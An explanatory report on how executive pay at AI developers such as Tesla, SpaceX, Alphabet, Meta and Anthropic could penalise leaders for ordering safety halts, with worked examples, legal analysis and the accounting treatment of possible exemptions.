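# Exempting safety halts from executive pay penalties at AI companies

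## How can a safety halt reduce an executive's pay?

A safety-halt exemption is a term in an executive's pay agreement that protects the executive's pay if a safety halt causes a missed performance target. A safety halt is a decision to stop, delay or restrict the training or release of an artificial intelligence (AI) system because the company's leaders conclude that it could do too much harm. Companies that develop advanced AI earn money by training new systems and releasing them to customers, so a halt can reduce their revenue and stock market value. A chief executive whose pay depends partly on either measure may therefore lose money by ordering a halt.

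Such halts do occur. In July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that the company had deactivated a model after a breach at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models (Nolan, 2026, *Has OpenAI already quietly hit pause on some AI development?*). In September, the four biggest AI labs endorsed slower development, a position that Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, summed up as safety over growth, even at a cost. How much of that cost executives would bear depends on how their companies pay them.

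### The parts of an executive's pay

The chief executive of a large American company usually receives a fixed salary, an annual cash bonus and shares. The bonus depends on the year's results, which the board may measure by revenue, earnings, cash flow or a list of strategic goals. The company promises the shares in advance, but they vest, meaning they become the executive's own, only when stated conditions are met.

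A time-vested award gives the executive shares for staying in the job until a certain date, whatever the company's results. A performance award gives the shares only if the company also meets stated targets. These may be operating targets, such as revenue, profit or products delivered, or market-value targets, which are based on the share price or the total value of the company's shares. Some awards use both kinds. Elon Musk's award at the carmaker Tesla combines market-value targets with targets for vehicles, robotaxis and robots, and the chip company Broadcom has made an award to its chief executive depend on revenue from AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Median pay for CEOs rose nearly 6% in 2025* (2026).

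Most of a chief executive's pay typically comes in shares. The Associated Press (2026) looked at 337 chief executives in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and found a median salary of $1.3 million for 2025, a median bonus of $2.7 million and median stock awards of $10.9 million. (Median total pay was $17.7 million, which is not the sum of the medians of its parts.) At least one AI developer, Anthropic, fits this pattern. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year*, reported that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, received $18 million in 2025, mostly in stock. A halt would therefore cost an executive much less if it took away only the year's bonus than if it took away the shares.

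Hylas and Sine (2025) found in *Pulse on Pay* that 95% of S&P 500 companies use performance share units, which are promises of shares that depend on meeting targets. They also found that these units make up, on average, 60% of a chief executive's long-term awards. Performance is usually measured over three years. Most of these companies also grant restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that typically vest over time.

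Long-term time-vested share awards may be regaining favour. In 2026 ISS, a proxy adviser (a firm that recommends to investors how to vote), began to count time-vested awards in a company's favour if the vesting period and any required holding period afterwards together last at least five years. Fewer than 10% of S&P 500 companies have such awards, according to *2026 U.S. Proxy Season* (Benedict and Sayo, 2026). This matters for safety halts because executives paid only in time-vested shares have no performance targets that a halt could make them miss.

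### Who sets the targets and decides whether the company met them

In a listed company, the compensation committee, a group of directors, makes most decisions about executive pay. The New York Stock Exchange requires every member to be independent, which roughly means that they are not managers and have no material business ties to the company. Under its rules, the committee must approve the goals that bear on the chief executive's pay and judge performance against them. It then sets the pay, alone or with the other independent directors. Nasdaq, the other main American exchange, also requires a committee and bars chief executives from the room while it deliberates or votes on their pay. Wachtell Lipton's *Compensation Committee Guide* (2026) describes both exchanges' rules.

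Neither exchange applies these requirements to every company. Private companies are outside the listing rules, and a "controlled company", in which one person, group or company holds more than half the votes for directors, can claim an exemption from the committee requirements. Anthropic, which has applied to list on Nasdaq, describes itself as a controlled company in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) because an entity that belongs to its seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, will have the power to elect most of the board. The independence of the directors who set executives' targets may therefore vary among AI developers.

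Each financial year, the committee sets targets based on the company's business plans and budgets. Once the results are in, it determines "whether and to what extent" the company met its goals, in the words of PwC's *Serving on and chairing the compensation committee* (2026). A safety-halt exemption would operate at this last step, called certification. The certified figure can differ from the one in the audited accounts, since many pay plans already use adjusted measures of profit or cash flow.

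American regulators mostly leave decisions about executive pay to companies. A listed company must disclose its top executives' pay and the criteria behind it, and must give shareholders an advisory "say-on-pay" vote. The SEC, the federal agency that oversees the securities markets, has no jurisdiction over the amount or type of pay.

Committees set targets well ahead, so an unplanned event can upset them. CAP (2026), a pay consultancy, noted that companies did not anticipate the size of the 2025 US tariffs when they set their annual goals early that year, or their three-year goals as far back as 2023. Similarly, an AI developer's committee might set a revenue target in February on the assumption that a new model will go on sale in June, then learn in May that the model can do something dangerous.

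### Two ways to lose money

A halt can reduce an executive's wealth in two ways. It can make the company miss a target, so that promised shares never vest. It can also lower the share price, so that the shares the executive keeps are worth less. A hypothetical company shows how the two combine.

The company has 1 billion shares trading at $500 each, so it is worth $500 billion. Its chief executive owns 2 million shares and will receive 1 million more if annual revenue reaches $50 billion, but nothing from this award if revenue falls short. Revenue is on track to reach $52 billion. Then the company discovers a serious risk in its newest model, and the chief executive orders a 90-day safety halt. Older products stay on sale, so most of the revenue continues, but revenue for the year is only $48 billion and the share price drops to $450.

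| | No halt | 90-day halt | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $52 billion | $48 billion | $4 billion |
| Share price | $500 | $450 | $50 |
| 2 million shares already owned | $1,000 million | $900 million | $100 million |
| 1 million shares from the award | $500 million | $0 | $500 million |
| Chief executive's total | $1,500 million | $900 million | $600 million |

The chief executive loses $600 million: $500 million because the award does not vest, and $100 million because the shares already owned have fallen in price. (This leaves out tax, and treats the award as good as earned before the halt.)

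An ordinary shareholder loses 10%, while the chief executive loses 40% of the combined value of the owned and promised shares. The revenue target accounts for the entire difference. Performance awards are meant to give executives the same interests as shareholders, and perhaps they do in most years, but here the award makes the person who has to order the halt lose four times as much, in proportion, as the company's investors.

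The target also makes the chief executive's loss jump suddenly instead of growing steadily with the length of the halt. If the lost revenue builds up evenly, at about $44 million a day, the company has lost $2 billion after 45 days. Revenue for the year still comes to $50 billion, and the award vests in full. If the halt lasts one more day, the chief executive loses 1 million shares. The length of halt that triggers this loss depends on how far ahead of its target the company was, not on how dangerous the model is.

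The all-or-nothing award is easier to follow, but many real awards are less harsh because they pay on a scale between a threshold and a maximum. If the example award paid half the shares at revenue of $45 billion, rising in a straight line to all of them at $50 billion, the chief executive would receive 800,000 shares at $48 billion. Missing the target would then cost 200,000 shares, worth $100 million at the old price, instead of the full $500 million.

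In the example, $4 billion of missing revenue can take $50 billion off the company's value because investors pay for many years of future profit, and a halt may change what they expect of those years. They may think that the next model will also be late, or that customers will move to a competitor and stay there. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advises prospective investors to check whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases or limit how the company makes money from its most capable models. Government orders raise a similar worry. In June 2026, during a standoff between Anthropic and the US administration, commentators quoted by Fortune (2026) said that a developer could lose billions in revenue to such an order, and that the dispute could hurt Anthropic's future valuation and share price. None of this establishes that a voluntary halt would cut a share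 price by 10%, which is an assumption of the example. Investors might even reward a halt if they believed that it had prevented a disaster.

The chief executive may also recover the loss on the shares, but not the lost award. If the company fixes the model, releases it and wins back its customers, the share price may return to $500, restoring the $100 million unless the chief executive has sold in the meantime. Revenue that arrives the following January counts towards the new year, and by then a performance award based only on the previous year's results has lapsed.

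Which loss is larger depends on how many shares the executive already owns. The executive in the example loses more from the award, but a founder with a very large holding could easily lose more from the fall in share price. Anthropic's seven co-founders each hold about 240 million shares, worth some $14 billion, according to *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A 10% fall in price would reduce the value of each co-founder's shares by $1.4 billion, apart from any loss on an award.

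Under a market-value target, a fall in the share price can cause both losses. If the example company's chief executive needed the company to be worth $500 billion on the test date, rather than to reach a certain revenue, the drop to $450 a share would prevent vesting. The chief executive would lose the award because of investors' reaction to the halt, even if sales had hardly suffered.

### The proposal

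Under the proposal, the compensation committee would estimate at the end of the year what revenue would have been without the qualifying halt, and compare that estimate with the revenue target. In the example, the estimate is $52 billion, which is above the $50 billion target, so the committee would certify the target as met and the 1 million shares would vest. The proposal covers only qualifying halts because a board would not want to excuse every delay that a manager describes as a safety measure.

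Committees can sometimes reach a similar result without such a term. According to Wachtell Lipton's guide, a committee may need to use its discretion in unforeseen circumstances, when preset financial goals no longer measure performance meaningfully. But the committee would make this adjustment afterwards, if at all, and PwC warns that changing a plan already under way can look to investors like moving the goalposts. A chief executive deciding in May whether to stop a release cannot know what the committee will do the following February. An exemption written into the award at the start would establish that safety halts shouldn't reduce pay before anyone had a particular halt in mind, although the committee would still have to estimate the missing revenue.

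The exemption would not reverse the fall in the share price. The chief executive in the example would receive the 1 million shares, but at $450 each they would be worth $450 million, compared with $500 million without the halt. The 2 million shares already owned would still be down by $100 million. The total loss would fall from $600 million to $150 million, which is 10% of $1,500 million, the same proportion that every other shareholder loses.

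## Which AI executives have targets that a halt could cause them to miss?

A halt could reduce or delay what Elon Musk and Sundar Pichai receive from their share awards. Musk's awards at Tesla and SpaceX combine market-value targets with operating targets, and most of Pichai's award at Alphabet depends on changes in the value of Alphabet and two of its subsidiaries. At Meta, a low share price can delay the vesting of six executives' options but can't prevent it. The chief executive and president of Anthropic have no reported targets remaining. None of the main share awards made since late 2025 at these five companies has a revenue target like the one in the example.

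| Company and executive | Size of award | Targets | Deadline | What a halt could delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla: Elon Musk | 423.7 million shares | Company value of $2 trillion to $8.5 trillion, with 1 to 12 operating targets | 2035 | Driving-software subscriptions, robotaxis, robots, profit, company value |
| SpaceX: Elon Musk (Mars award) | 1 billion shares | Company value of up to $7.5 trillion, and a Mars colony of 1 million people | None | Company value |
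| SpaceX: Elon Musk (data-centre award) | About 300 million shares | Company value of $1.065 trillion to $6.565 trillion, and data centres in space | None reported | Company value, perhaps the data centres |
| Alphabet: Sundar Pichai | $301 million at target, plus $84 million in time-vested shares | Alphabet's return compared with other large companies; growth in the value of Waymo and Wing | End of 2027 and 2028 for Alphabet's return; three years for Waymo and Wing | All of them |
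| Meta: six executives, not including Mark Zuckerberg | About 654,000 options each | Share price of $1,116.08 to $3,727.12 | 14 February 2028 for early vesting | Early vesting |
| Anthropic: Dario and Daniela Amodei | About 2.9 million stock units each, plus options | None reported, apart from the public offering, now complete | Quarterly vesting over several years | Nothing |

### Musk's product and profit targets at Tesla

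Tesla develops AI that drives its cars and controls its humanoid robots. A safety halt might mean withdrawing a version of the driving software or stopping deliveries of a robot. Under the award that shareholders approved in November 2025, Musk can earn about 12% of the company over ten years. The shares come in 12 equal tranches, or portions, which he earns separately.

Each tranche has its own market-value target, from $2 trillion for the first to $8.5 trillion for the last. Tesla must also meet a growing number of operating targets: any one of a list of 12 for the first tranche, any two for the second, and so on up to all 12. Meridian's *Tesla Shareholders Approve 2025 CEO Performance Award* (2025), a pay consultancy's summary, gives the list:

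- 20 million vehicles delivered
- 10 million active subscriptions to the driving software
- 1 million robots delivered
- 1 million robotaxis in commercial operation
- eight targets for adjusted EBITDA (a measure of profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation), rising from $50 billion to $400 billion, with the $400 billion target counting three times.

A halt to the driving software would directly threaten the subscription and robotaxi targets, and a halt to the robots would threaten the robot target. But Musk can use any combination of targets, and the vehicle target and the eight profit targets are enough for the first nine tranches. He needs to meet one of the three AI product targets for the tenth tranche, two for the eleventh and all three for the twelfth.

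That probably understates the effect of a long halt. Tesla's EBITDA was about $13 billion when the board made the award, and the company would probably need to sell a great deal of AI to reach $400 billion. A halt could also hold down Tesla's market value, and every tranche requires the company to reach a market value target.

Musk must pay Tesla $334.09 for each share that vests, in cash or by giving up shares, so he gains only the amount by which the share price exceeds that. On the share count that Meridian uses, one tranche would be worth about $10 billion to Musk if Tesla were valued at $2 trillion, and about $81 billion at $8.5 trillion. If a halt to the robots in 2035 left Tesla just short of delivering a million of them, with every other target met, it could cost Musk the $81 billion.

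A similar halt in 2027 would probably not cost Musk any shares, because Tesla would have eight years to catch up. Shares vest after seven and a half years if Musk earns them before the fifth anniversary of the grant, and after ten years if he earns them later. If a halt in 2030 pushed a target past that anniversary, Musk would have to wait, and stay employed at Tesla, two and a half years longer for the shares tied to that target, but he would not lose them.

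### Awards without a deadline at SpaceX

SpaceX became an AI developer in February 2026, when it merged with Musk's AI company, xAI. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s proposed pay package in SpaceX’s IPO filing* that the deal valued the AI business at $250 billion. In the months before its June 2026 public offering, SpaceX promised Musk about 1.3 billion shares in two awards. At the highest market-value targets, the awards would be worth about $760 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Could Earn $760 Billion From His SpaceX Pay Packages* (2026).

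The larger award consists of 1 billion shares in 15 equal tranches, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX to Reward Musk for Mars Colony With 1 Million People* (2026). A tranche vests only if SpaceX reaches that tranche's market-value target and establishes a permanent Mars colony with at least 1 million inhabitants. *Proposed SpaceX IPO Makes ‘Moonshot’ Literal* (Ervine, 2026) quotes the company's prospectus as setting no time limit but requiring that Musk still work for SpaceX when the board certifies the result.

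Musk's SpaceX award has no deadline, so a halt could delay it but not make him miss it, at least while he remains employed. If a halt pushed SpaceX below a market-value target, he could wait for the price to recover. The Mars colony is a far bigger obstacle to the award than any halt. Roytburg wrote that estimates of the Mars timeline range from several decades to never.

The smaller award replaced one that Musk held at xAI. It requires SpaceX to complete data centres away from Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year, and to reach market values that rise over 12 tranches from $1.065 trillion to $6.565 trillion. These details come from a commentator's newsletter, Amuse on X's *Why SpaceX's S-1 Is the Century's Most Important Corporate Document*, which puts the award at 60.4 million shares. Ervine puts it at 300 million, almost exactly five times as many, so a five-for-one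 share split may explain the difference.

A halt to training would leave SpaceX with less immediate use for new data centres. But the target is based on how much computing capacity SpaceX builds, regardless of how the company uses it, and SpaceX could keep building during a halt.

A halt is more likely to affect the market-value targets. SpaceX's AI business took in $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, so a 90-day halt would cost it little revenue by the standards of these awards. But the company estimated in its prospectus that its potential market was $28.5 trillion, of which $26.5 trillion was AI. Investors who believed that estimate could respond to a halt by reducing the company's market value by much more than the lost revenue.

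### Pichai's returns relative to other companies

In March 2026 Alphabet's compensation committee made a new three-year award to Pichai, who is chief executive of both Alphabet and Google. Alphabet's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) gives the conditions, all of which also require Pichai to stay employed:

- **Alphabet performance shares**, with a target value of $126 million in two equal tranches. The number that vests depends on Alphabet's total shareholder return (the change in share price plus dividends) relative to the companies in the S&P 100, an index of very large American companies. The committee measures the return over 2026–2027 for one tranche and 2026–2028 for the other. Pichai can receive anything from none of the target number to twice that number.
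- **Units in Waymo and Wing**, Alphabet's self-driving taxi and drone delivery subsidiaries, with target values of about $130 million and $45 million. The number depends on how much the value of each subsidiary's units increases over three years. It also ranges from zero to twice the target, and Pichai earns nothing from a subsidiary whose units do not rise in value.
- **Time-vested Alphabet shares** worth $84 million at the grant, which vest in instalments until January 2029.

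Performance determines $301 million of the $385 million target value, or 78%. Pichai's salary is $2 million, and he isn't eligible for an annual bonus, so he has no yearly revenue or profit target that a halt could cause him to miss.

Halting one of Google's AI models could reduce executives' Alphabet performance shares if investors sold Alphabet stock and kept its competitors'. If all the leading developers halted together, the stock prices of several other S&P 100 companies might fall too, which could partly protect Alphabet's relative position, though much of the index has little to do with AI. The target is therefore likely to penalise halting alone more than halting alongside rivals, even though halting alone may already be the harder decision.

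If Waymo took its driving software off the road for safety reasons and its units did not grow in value over the three years, Pichai would lose the whole $130 million, even if Alphabet's shares did well.

Alphabet's other senior executives have less pay at stake. Anat Ashkenazi, the chief financial officer, received performance shares with a target value of $10 million in April 2026 and $20 million in time-vested shares, according to Alphabet.

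### Meta's options vest whatever the share price

In March 2026, Meta granted options to six senior executives, including its chief technology officer and chief product officer. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the exercise price. Zillman (2026) reported in *Meta executives could earn nearly $1 billion each* that each executive's options would be worth up to $625.6 million if Meta's value rose from about $1.5 trillion to $9 trillion by 2031.

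The exercise prices run from $1,116.08 to $3,727.12 a share. The options can vest without any growth in Meta's market value, although *Meta's New Executive Pay Plan Ties Nearly $1 Billion to Stock Performance* (Chen and Yu, 2026) describes the grants as tied solely to that growth. The description is accurate for the options' value. According to a copy of the chief legal officer's disclosure published by OPI Insider (2026), a whole tranche vests on the day Meta's share price reaches its exercise price, if that happens on or before 14 February 2028. Tranches that haven't vested by then vest over time as long as the executive stays at Meta: 6/16 of the options on 15 February 2028 and another 1/16 each quarter, ending on 15 August 2030.

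Suppose Meta's shares are heading for $1,120 in January 2028, and a safety halt holds them at $1,100. The executives miss early vesting of the lowest-priced tranche of options. They still get 6/16 of it in February and the rest over the next two and a half years. They then need the share price to rise above $1,116.08 before the options expire.

A safety-halt exemption would not help Meta's executives much. The compensation committee could treat the price target as met and let the tranche vest immediately, but the options would only let the executives buy a share worth $1,100 for $1,116.08. To make up the loss, the committee would have to lower the exercise price or extend the options' term, and both go beyond excusing a missed target.

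Zuckerberg, the chief executive, received none of these options. He takes a $1 salary and gets no bonus or new shares, according to Meta's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2026). But he owns roughly 13% of the company, and Zillman put his fortune at $187 billion. If nearly all of that was Meta stock, a 10% fall in the share price would cost him close to $19 billion, and he could not recover that loss through any vesting term.

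Robin Ferracone, a pay consultant whom Zillman interviewed, expects other technology companies to copy Meta's awards, though Ferracone generally dislikes awards this large because "they create undue risk-taking". Meridian also thinks competition in AI may make such awards necessary to keep executives.

### Anthropic's awards depend on staying

Dario and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and president, each received about 2.4 million restricted stock units in February 2026 and another 537,000 in July, as well as about 1.4 million options. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Amodei made US$18 million last year* (2026) reported that the units depend partly on their staying at the company and partly on its initial public offering. *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) reported that the units vest quarterly over several years after the offering.

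A halt in the summer of 2026 could have delayed these awards, since a company that had just stopped selling its best model might well have postponed its listing. On 18 November Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 for trading on Nasdaq, and two days later it announced that the offering had closed. A halt can therefore no longer delay the awards by postponing the listing, and the Amodeis now only have to stay at the company to receive them.

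Neither Reuters nor Gerut reported any revenue, market-value or safety condition on the awards. Both wrote in October, but *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic later amended its prospectus to add third-quarter results and new text on AI safety. Unless an amendment also changed the awards, a safety-halt exemption would have nothing to adjust.

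The Amodeis would still lose money if a halt lowered the share price. At the offering price of $83, each one's holding is worth about $20 billion, so a 10% fall would cost $2 billion, about eight times the value of the 2026 stock units. (The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stock, so the personal loss may be smaller, but Gerut notes that the pledges are not legally binding.)

The chief executives of Meta and Anthropic would gain nothing from an exemption under the terms reported so far, but Musk at Tesla and Pichai at Alphabet could gain a lot. Tesla's award is the only one of these with profit targets. If a halt reduced profit, the board could add an estimate of the lost profit to the actual result. For the other awards, a board would have to estimate how a halt had affected a share price, a subsidiary's value or a construction schedule.

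### Do any pay goals reward restraint?

A company could also encourage caution directly by paying executives for meeting a safety goal. Few companies have any AI goal in their pay plans, and most of the known goals reward using more AI.

The pay consultancy Pearl Meyer reviewed about 2,500 proxy statements filed in 2026, which are the documents companies send to shareholders before annual meetings. It found 58 companies, about 2%, that took AI into account in executive incentives. Haggerty reports in *AI in Incentive Plans* that about seven of the 58 (12%) had an explicit AI measure. Another 60% included AI in broader goals, such as modernising the business, and 28% considered it when judging an executive's individual performance.

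Most of these companies reward adopting AI, building the ability to use it or reorganising the business around it. One unnamed organisation comes closest to rewarding restraint, by judging an executive partly on setting guidelines for AI use and managing the risks. A financial services company also has goals for AI governance, but combines them with goals for adoption and deployment. As Haggerty describes them, neither organisation's goals reward stopping a project.

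*AI as a Performance Metric* (Batish and Gordon), published by the research firm Equilar, gives examples of AI targets in executive pay, mostly from 2025 proxy statements. It doesn't say how many companies Equilar examined, and none of its examples rewards restraint. The chip company Qorvo gives a 20% weight to exploring and deploying AI tools. Juniper Networks gives 10% to winning "the AI opportunity", which it links to revenue growth, and Recursion Pharmaceuticals gives about 16.7% to leading an AI revolution in drug research. Ralph Lauren planned to replace its citizenship and sustainability measures with AI ones.

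Most of the companies in both surveys use AI rather than develop advanced models, so their goals are weak evidence of what an AI developer's board would choose. Still, a developer that wanted to reward caution in executive pay would find few examples to copy. Investors have asked for safety goals in at least one related area. Proxy Impact's *Report on the Feasibility of Linking Child Safety Improvements to Executive Compensation* (2026) supported a shareholder proposal that Meta's compensation committee study whether to make senior executives' pay depend partly on child safety. The proposal asked only for a report, and a child-safety goal would not protect executives' pay if they halted an AI model.

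Neither the published descriptions of the five companies' awards nor the two surveys mention a safety-halt exemption, although Tesla's award has a clause on outside events. An AI developer could still have adopted such an exemption. Summaries of awards leave things out, and Alphabet warns that its summary is subject to the full award agreements. Pearl Meyer and Equilar were looking for AI goals and could easily have missed a term that excludes losses. Private developers don't have to publish their executives' awards.

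## Can a board lawfully write such an exemption?

A board can probably write a safety-halt exemption into a new award. American company law, securities law and accounting rules don't forbid one, as long as well-informed directors with nothing to gain from it approve it. Many boards could also excuse a missed target under existing awards, because share plans often let the compensation committee waive targets. But a waiver after the halt can increase the company's reported expense, and an executive deciding whether to halt can't rely on getting one.

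### What existing share plans allow

Large companies usually grant shares under a plan that covers many employees. An award agreement with each executive sets the terms of a particular award. Tesla published both kinds of document with its *Form 8-K* (2025).

Plans commonly require the committee to adjust awards after events that change the company's shares or structure. Tesla's clause requires the committee to adjust performance targets after a stock split, merger, spin-off or similar event, to prevent "diminution or enlargement of the benefits" that the company intended to provide. For example, a company that spun off a division with a fifth of its revenue might lower a revenue target by a fifth. A safety halt changes neither the shares nor the structure, so it would not trigger this clause. Some other companies' plans also allow adjustments for unusual or non-recurring events, and a committee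 could reasonably apply that wording to a long halt.

Tesla's plan also lets the committee "reduce or waive any performance objectives" at its sole discretion after granting performance shares, even if nothing unusual has happened. So if Tesla halted its robots, the committee could waive a robot target for the executive in charge of them without having to treat other executives the same way.

The committee has less freedom with options. It can't lower an option's exercise price without shareholder approval, and the board can't remove that restriction from the plan.

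The plan's waiver power does not seem to apply to Elon Musk's 2025 award. The award covers about twice as many shares as the plan sets aside for him, and its agreement has its own rules for adjustments and amendments. Tesla can change the agreement only through a written contract with Musk, at the direction of its disinterested directors. Shareholders might also have to vote, since Nasdaq requires their approval for material amendments to share awards.

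### Tesla's clause on outside events

Musk's pay agreement with Tesla already contains something close to a safety-halt exemption. A "covered event" can allow him to earn shares even though Tesla has missed operating targets. The event must be outside Tesla's control and must substantially harm its ability to meet the target for driving-software subscriptions, robots or robotaxis. Harm only to vehicle deliveries or profit does not qualify.

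The agreement lists changes in international, federal, state and local law and regulation, as well as "other governmental action or inaction", if they prohibit or restrict the design, sale, manufacture or operation of the driving software, robots or robotaxis. The list, which is not exhaustive, also includes natural disasters, wars, pandemics and similar events that impair Tesla's operations.

A covered event never excuses Musk from meeting a market-value target, and it makes the test stricter. Tesla's average market value must normally reach the target over both the previous six months and the previous 30 days. For Musk to benefit from a covered event, the average over the previous year must also reach it.

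Musk can't use the clause until after the third anniversary of the grant, which falls on 3 September 2028. The agreement applies this condition to the date of the market-value test, but Tesla's summary for shareholders applies it to the event. If regulators banned robotaxis in 2027, the ban could help Musk from September 2028 under the agreement, but never under the summary. The agreement should prevail, because Tesla made the summary subject to it.

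The agreement is less clear about how many missed targets one event can excuse. The clause's heading refers only to the three product targets, so a robotaxi ban might excuse only the robotaxi target. But the clause allows Musk to earn a tranche "despite not meeting the required number of Operational Milestones", which could include the profit targets, and under the agreement, headings are not to be used for interpretation. However, the agreement also states that one event may affect more than one product target. That statement would be largely unnecessary if any covered event excused every operating target.

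Tesla's disinterested directors have final authority to decide whether the company has met the operating targets, as long as they act in good faith and consistently with the award's objectives. They may not unreasonably withhold or delay approval, which gives Musk some protection against a reluctant board.

A voluntary safety halt would probably not qualify, because Tesla controls its own decision to stop. Musk could argue that the danger was outside Tesla's control and that the halt was only a response to it. This argument would be fairly strong if outsiders had hacked the robots, but weak if Tesla's engineers had found a flaw in their own software. Some cases would be borderline, such as Tesla withdrawing its software after a regulator opened an investigation but before the regulator ordered anything.

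The clause could therefore give Musk a financial reason to wait for a regulator to order a halt. In the earlier example, a voluntary halt to the robots in 2035 cost Musk a tranche worth $81 billion. If a regulator had ordered the same halt, Musk could still have earned the tranche, provided Tesla's market value had stayed high enough for a year. Tesla and Musk could remove this difference by adding qualifying voluntary halts to the list of covered events.

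### How much freedom directors have

Directors owe the company a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before deciding, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to put the company's interests above their own. Delaware's courts, which decide many of the leading American company cases, usually defer to independent directors on pay. Under the "business judgment rule", the courts presume that the directors were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed that their decision served the company.

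A shareholder can try to overcome that presumption or to prove "waste", meaning that the company gave something away for almost nothing. Both are difficult. In 2006 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled for Disney's directors in a case about a severance package worth about $130 million for a president who had stayed 14 months.

Independent directors could give a plausible business reason for a safety-halt exemption. They might say that the company benefits if its chief executive is willing to stop a release that could lead to lawsuits, lost customers or a disaster. Their position would be weaker if the chief executive had drafted the exemption and they had approved it without discussion.

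Courts may defer less to the board if the executive controls the company or has close ties to the directors. The defendants may then have to prove that both the process and the terms were fair. In January 2024 a Delaware judge cancelled Musk's 2018 pay award at Tesla, finding that Musk had controlled the process and that shareholders had voted on incomplete information. The state's Supreme Court restored the award in December 2025 because it considered cancellation the wrong remedy. In April 2026, Musk and Tesla signed an agreement on how he would exercise the options, according to Tesla's *Form S-8*.

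Delaware's legislature had already made such challenges harder in March 2025. State law now generally protects a pay deal with a controlling shareholder if a properly informed committee of disinterested directors approves it in good faith. Approval by disinterested shareholders can also protect it. This could help the boards of AI developers whose founders hold most of the votes, but only if those boards include directors who are actually disinterested.

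Texas, whose law governs Tesla's 2025 award, gives directors even more protection. In May 2025 it wrote its business judgment rule into statute. To hold a director of a listed company liable for a business decision, a shareholder must now prove something as serious as fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of law.

Texas also allows a listed company to require that shareholders hold a minimum stake, which it can set as high as 3% of its shares, before they can sue on its behalf. Tesla set its minimum at 3%, and in November 2025 its shareholders rejected a proposal to repeal the requirement by 1,821 million votes to 611 million. The shares in Musk's award, about 12% of the company, were worth $141.5 billion when granted, according to Meridian Compensation Partners (2025). At that price, a shareholder or group would have needed about $35 billion of Tesla stock to bring such a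 case.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of other people the company materially affects, and the company's stated public purpose. The directors meet this duty if their decision is informed and disinterested and a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve it.

Directors of a public benefit corporation could therefore defend an exemption partly on the ground that it protects the public. An ordinary corporation's directors should also be able to justify one, but ultimately they would have to tie it to shareholders' interests. The balancing duty does not require any board to adopt an exemption, and it does not allow a chief executive who sits on the board to help decide on their own exemption.

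### What the company must tell shareholders

Under Item 402(b) of the SEC's Regulation S-K, a listed company must explain how it decided its top executives' pay. The explanation may need to cover, among other things, whether the committee can pay an award when a target has been missed, whether it has done so, and for which executives. If a target uses a figure that differs from the accounts, the company must explain how it calculates that figure from its audited financial statements.

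After its halt, the example company would have to explain in its proxy statement why the committee had certified revenue of $52 billion instead of the reported $48 billion. The company could keep a target secret if disclosing it would cause competitive harm, but would then have to discuss how hard the target was to meet.

On 13 November 2026, the SEC proposed rewriting these rules. Its proposal, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), would keep but simplify the section in which companies discuss their pay decisions. The current rules remain in force, and Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) advises companies to follow them for their 2027 proxy statements. If the SEC adopted the new rules in 2027, most companies would not have to follow them until 2029.

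The proposal would limit the required disclosure to the chief executive and the chief financial officer. A company could then give its head of research an exemption without reporting it in the proxy statement, even if that person had the power to stop a training run.

Morrison Foerster also notes that the proposal would remove many lists of example topics and leave companies to judge what information is material. The current rule lists the committee's discretion as one such example. Even if that example were removed, a company would find it hard to argue that excusing a missed target was immaterial when the decision gave its chief executive hundreds of millions of dollars.

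One of the proposed tables could make an exemption easier to notice. It would track each share award every year until the award vested, expired or lapsed, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026). An investor who saw an award vest after a poor year could look for the reason.

A separate SEC proposal from May 2026 might matter more to AI developers. It would reduce pay disclosure for companies whose publicly held shares are worth less than $2 billion (Pay Governance, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Changes*, 2026). These companies would no longer have to discuss their pay decisions in detail or hold say-on-pay votes, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

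SpaceX and Anthropic are far above that limit, but the proposal would treat every newly listed company as if it were below the limit for at least five years. Davis Polk's *SEC proposes to significantly reduce executive compensation disclosure for many public companies* suggested that final rules could apply as early as the 2027 proxy season. Both companies listed in 2026, so they would probably qualify until 2031. Either could then adopt an exemption without having to explain it in detail or hold an advisory vote on it.

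### Why the accounting depends on timing

Companies record share awards as an expense even though they pay no cash. Topic 718 of the American accounting standards, issued by the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), sets different rules for operating targets and market-value targets.

When promised shares depend on an operating target, the company values each one at roughly the share price on the grant date. It records the expense only while it expects to meet the target, and reverses the expense if it misses.

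With a market-value target, the company builds the chance of missing the target into the value at the grant. It then records that lower value as an expense whether or not it meets the target, as long as the executive stays for the required period. Tesla, for example, gave Musk's award a preliminary accounting value of $87.75 billion, well below the $141.5 billion that the shares were worth. (The market-value targets explain only part of the gap, because Musk must also pay for the shares.)

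An exemption can therefore change the expense, and its timing affects the amount. Suppose the example company granted its chief executive the 1 million shares in February, when the price was $400. A year later, after the halt, the price is $450. Assume the company would have valued each promised share at $250 if the award had a market-value target instead.

| What happens | Expense with a revenue target | Expense with a market-value target |
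|---|---|---|
| No halt, and the company meets the target | $400 million | $250 million |
| Halt, and the award lapses | $0 | $250 million |
| Halt, with an exemption written at the grant | $400 million | Somewhat more than $250 million |
| Halt, and the committee waives the target a year after the grant | $450 million | About $700 million |

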